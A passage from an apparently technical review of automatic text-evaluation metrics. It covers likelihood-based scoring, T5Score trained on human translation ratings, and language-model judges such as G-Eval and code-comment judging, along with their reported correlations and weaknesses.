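Fu and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings than an earlier version. They don't identify the cause. Such tuning may concentrate probability on a narrower range of answer styles, which would lower the scores of good answers in other styles.

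The method was also expensive with the largest models, and Fu and colleagues tested on random samples of the datasets because of GPT-3's price. It also requires the probabilities of text that the model didn't write, which not every provider supplies, as Ohi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

### Training on human ratings

Qin and colleagues also keep the likelihood, but they change the model so that its probabilities reflect human ratings. They first train mT5 to produce translations and paraphrases. They then use pairs of translations of the same sentence, one of which people rated higher, and minimise

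loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + α × difference in ratings)

where f is the average log-probability of a translation's tokens and α is a constant. Suppose the better translation scores −1.2, the worse one −1.0, and the last term is 0.1. The loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the model until the better translation leads by at least 0.1. A larger difference in the ratings requires a larger lead. Half of the training examples reverse the direction and score the reference given the translation.

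This fixes the weakness in the first premise, because the score no longer depends on the assumption that typical text is good text. On translations from 2020, the ratings raised the 3.7-billion-parameter version's average correlation from 0.333 to 0.360, slightly above COMET's 0.354.

The improvement did not carry over to summaries. On a multilingual set of summaries, the version trained on translation ratings did worse than the versions trained without ratings. COMET and BLEURT, which also learned from translation ratings, did poorly too. The set has only 135 examples per language, too few for Qin and colleagues to train a version on it, but they could still use the version trained without ratings, which beat every competing metric on the set. Training on the ratings therefore taught the scorer about translation but made it less general.

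Even within translation, the kind of rating matters. Qin and colleagues trained some versions for one extra round on ratings in which annotators mark individual errors. This raised the smallest model's Pearson correlation for ranking English-to-German systems from 0.823 to 0.917 on a later test that used the same kind of rating.

T5Score also gives only one overall score, and a metric trained on overall quality doesn't measure every aspect of it equally well. When Qin and colleagues compared several metrics with ratings for particular kinds of error, all the metrics tracked accuracy errors much better than errors of fluency, style or terminology.

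### Asking for a verdict

G-Eval, which Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks a strong model to reason step by step and then rate the candidate, instead of using the candidate's likelihood as the score. The model gets its task knowledge partly from the instructions and partly from its general training. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, G-Eval had a correlation of 0.486 with SummEval's fluency ratings, the highest of any metric tested, compared with 0.342 for BARTScore.

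Its translation results ranged from 0.120 for Finnish-to-English to 0.520 for Russian-to-English. Lai and colleagues attribute this to instability across languages. But all seven published values are multiples of 0.02, as would be expected if it was tested on only 100 pairs per language. With so few pairs, chance could explain much of the variation.

Later systems help users write the instructions. *AutoMetrics* (2025) gives a language model descriptions of the task and the quality to be scored, along with examples of good and bad output. The model then explains what each score from 1 to 5 means. In *Attune*, the system presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a user comments on the scores and can select particular records as examples. A model rewrites the scoring instructions to reflect the comment, and the system scores every record again. Both approaches get their task knowledge from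 people who have it, which takes those people's time. They also require new scores for all the records after each revision, since scores given under the old instructions may no longer be comparable.

Katzy and colleagues tested eight recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, as judges of code comments. The judges received the original comment, the surrounding code and a list of 26 possible errors. They agreed with the experts better than BARTScore or BERTScore did. The best combinations of model and prompt reached a weighted kappa between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means chance agreement, but no judge reached 0.3 in Chinese.

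Some combinations of model and prompt often failed to produce a usable answer. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 VL returned empty answers for more than 60 per cent of the Polish prompts and 80 per cent of the Dutch ones, but it didn't have this problem with other prompts. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave answers that the program couldn't read for more than 20 per cent of prompts in some settings. A likelihood scorer avoids this particular problem because it always returns a number.

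Experts usually agreed when a judge rated a comment correct, but they found many of the comments it rated incorrect at least partially acceptable. The judges were good at detecting visible faults, such as runnable code or a web address inside a comment, but their average precision was close to zero for many other kinds of error, including most language errors. When the 26 error types were split among seven prompts, the judges found more of the real errors, mainly because they reported about twice as many errors in total.

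Several of the eight are small or fast models, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best current judges may do better. But the choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of prompt did, and no model was best at everything. Katzy and colleagues therefore advise retesting a judge for each new language. This requires some human labelling, which a general scorer would ideally make unnecessary.
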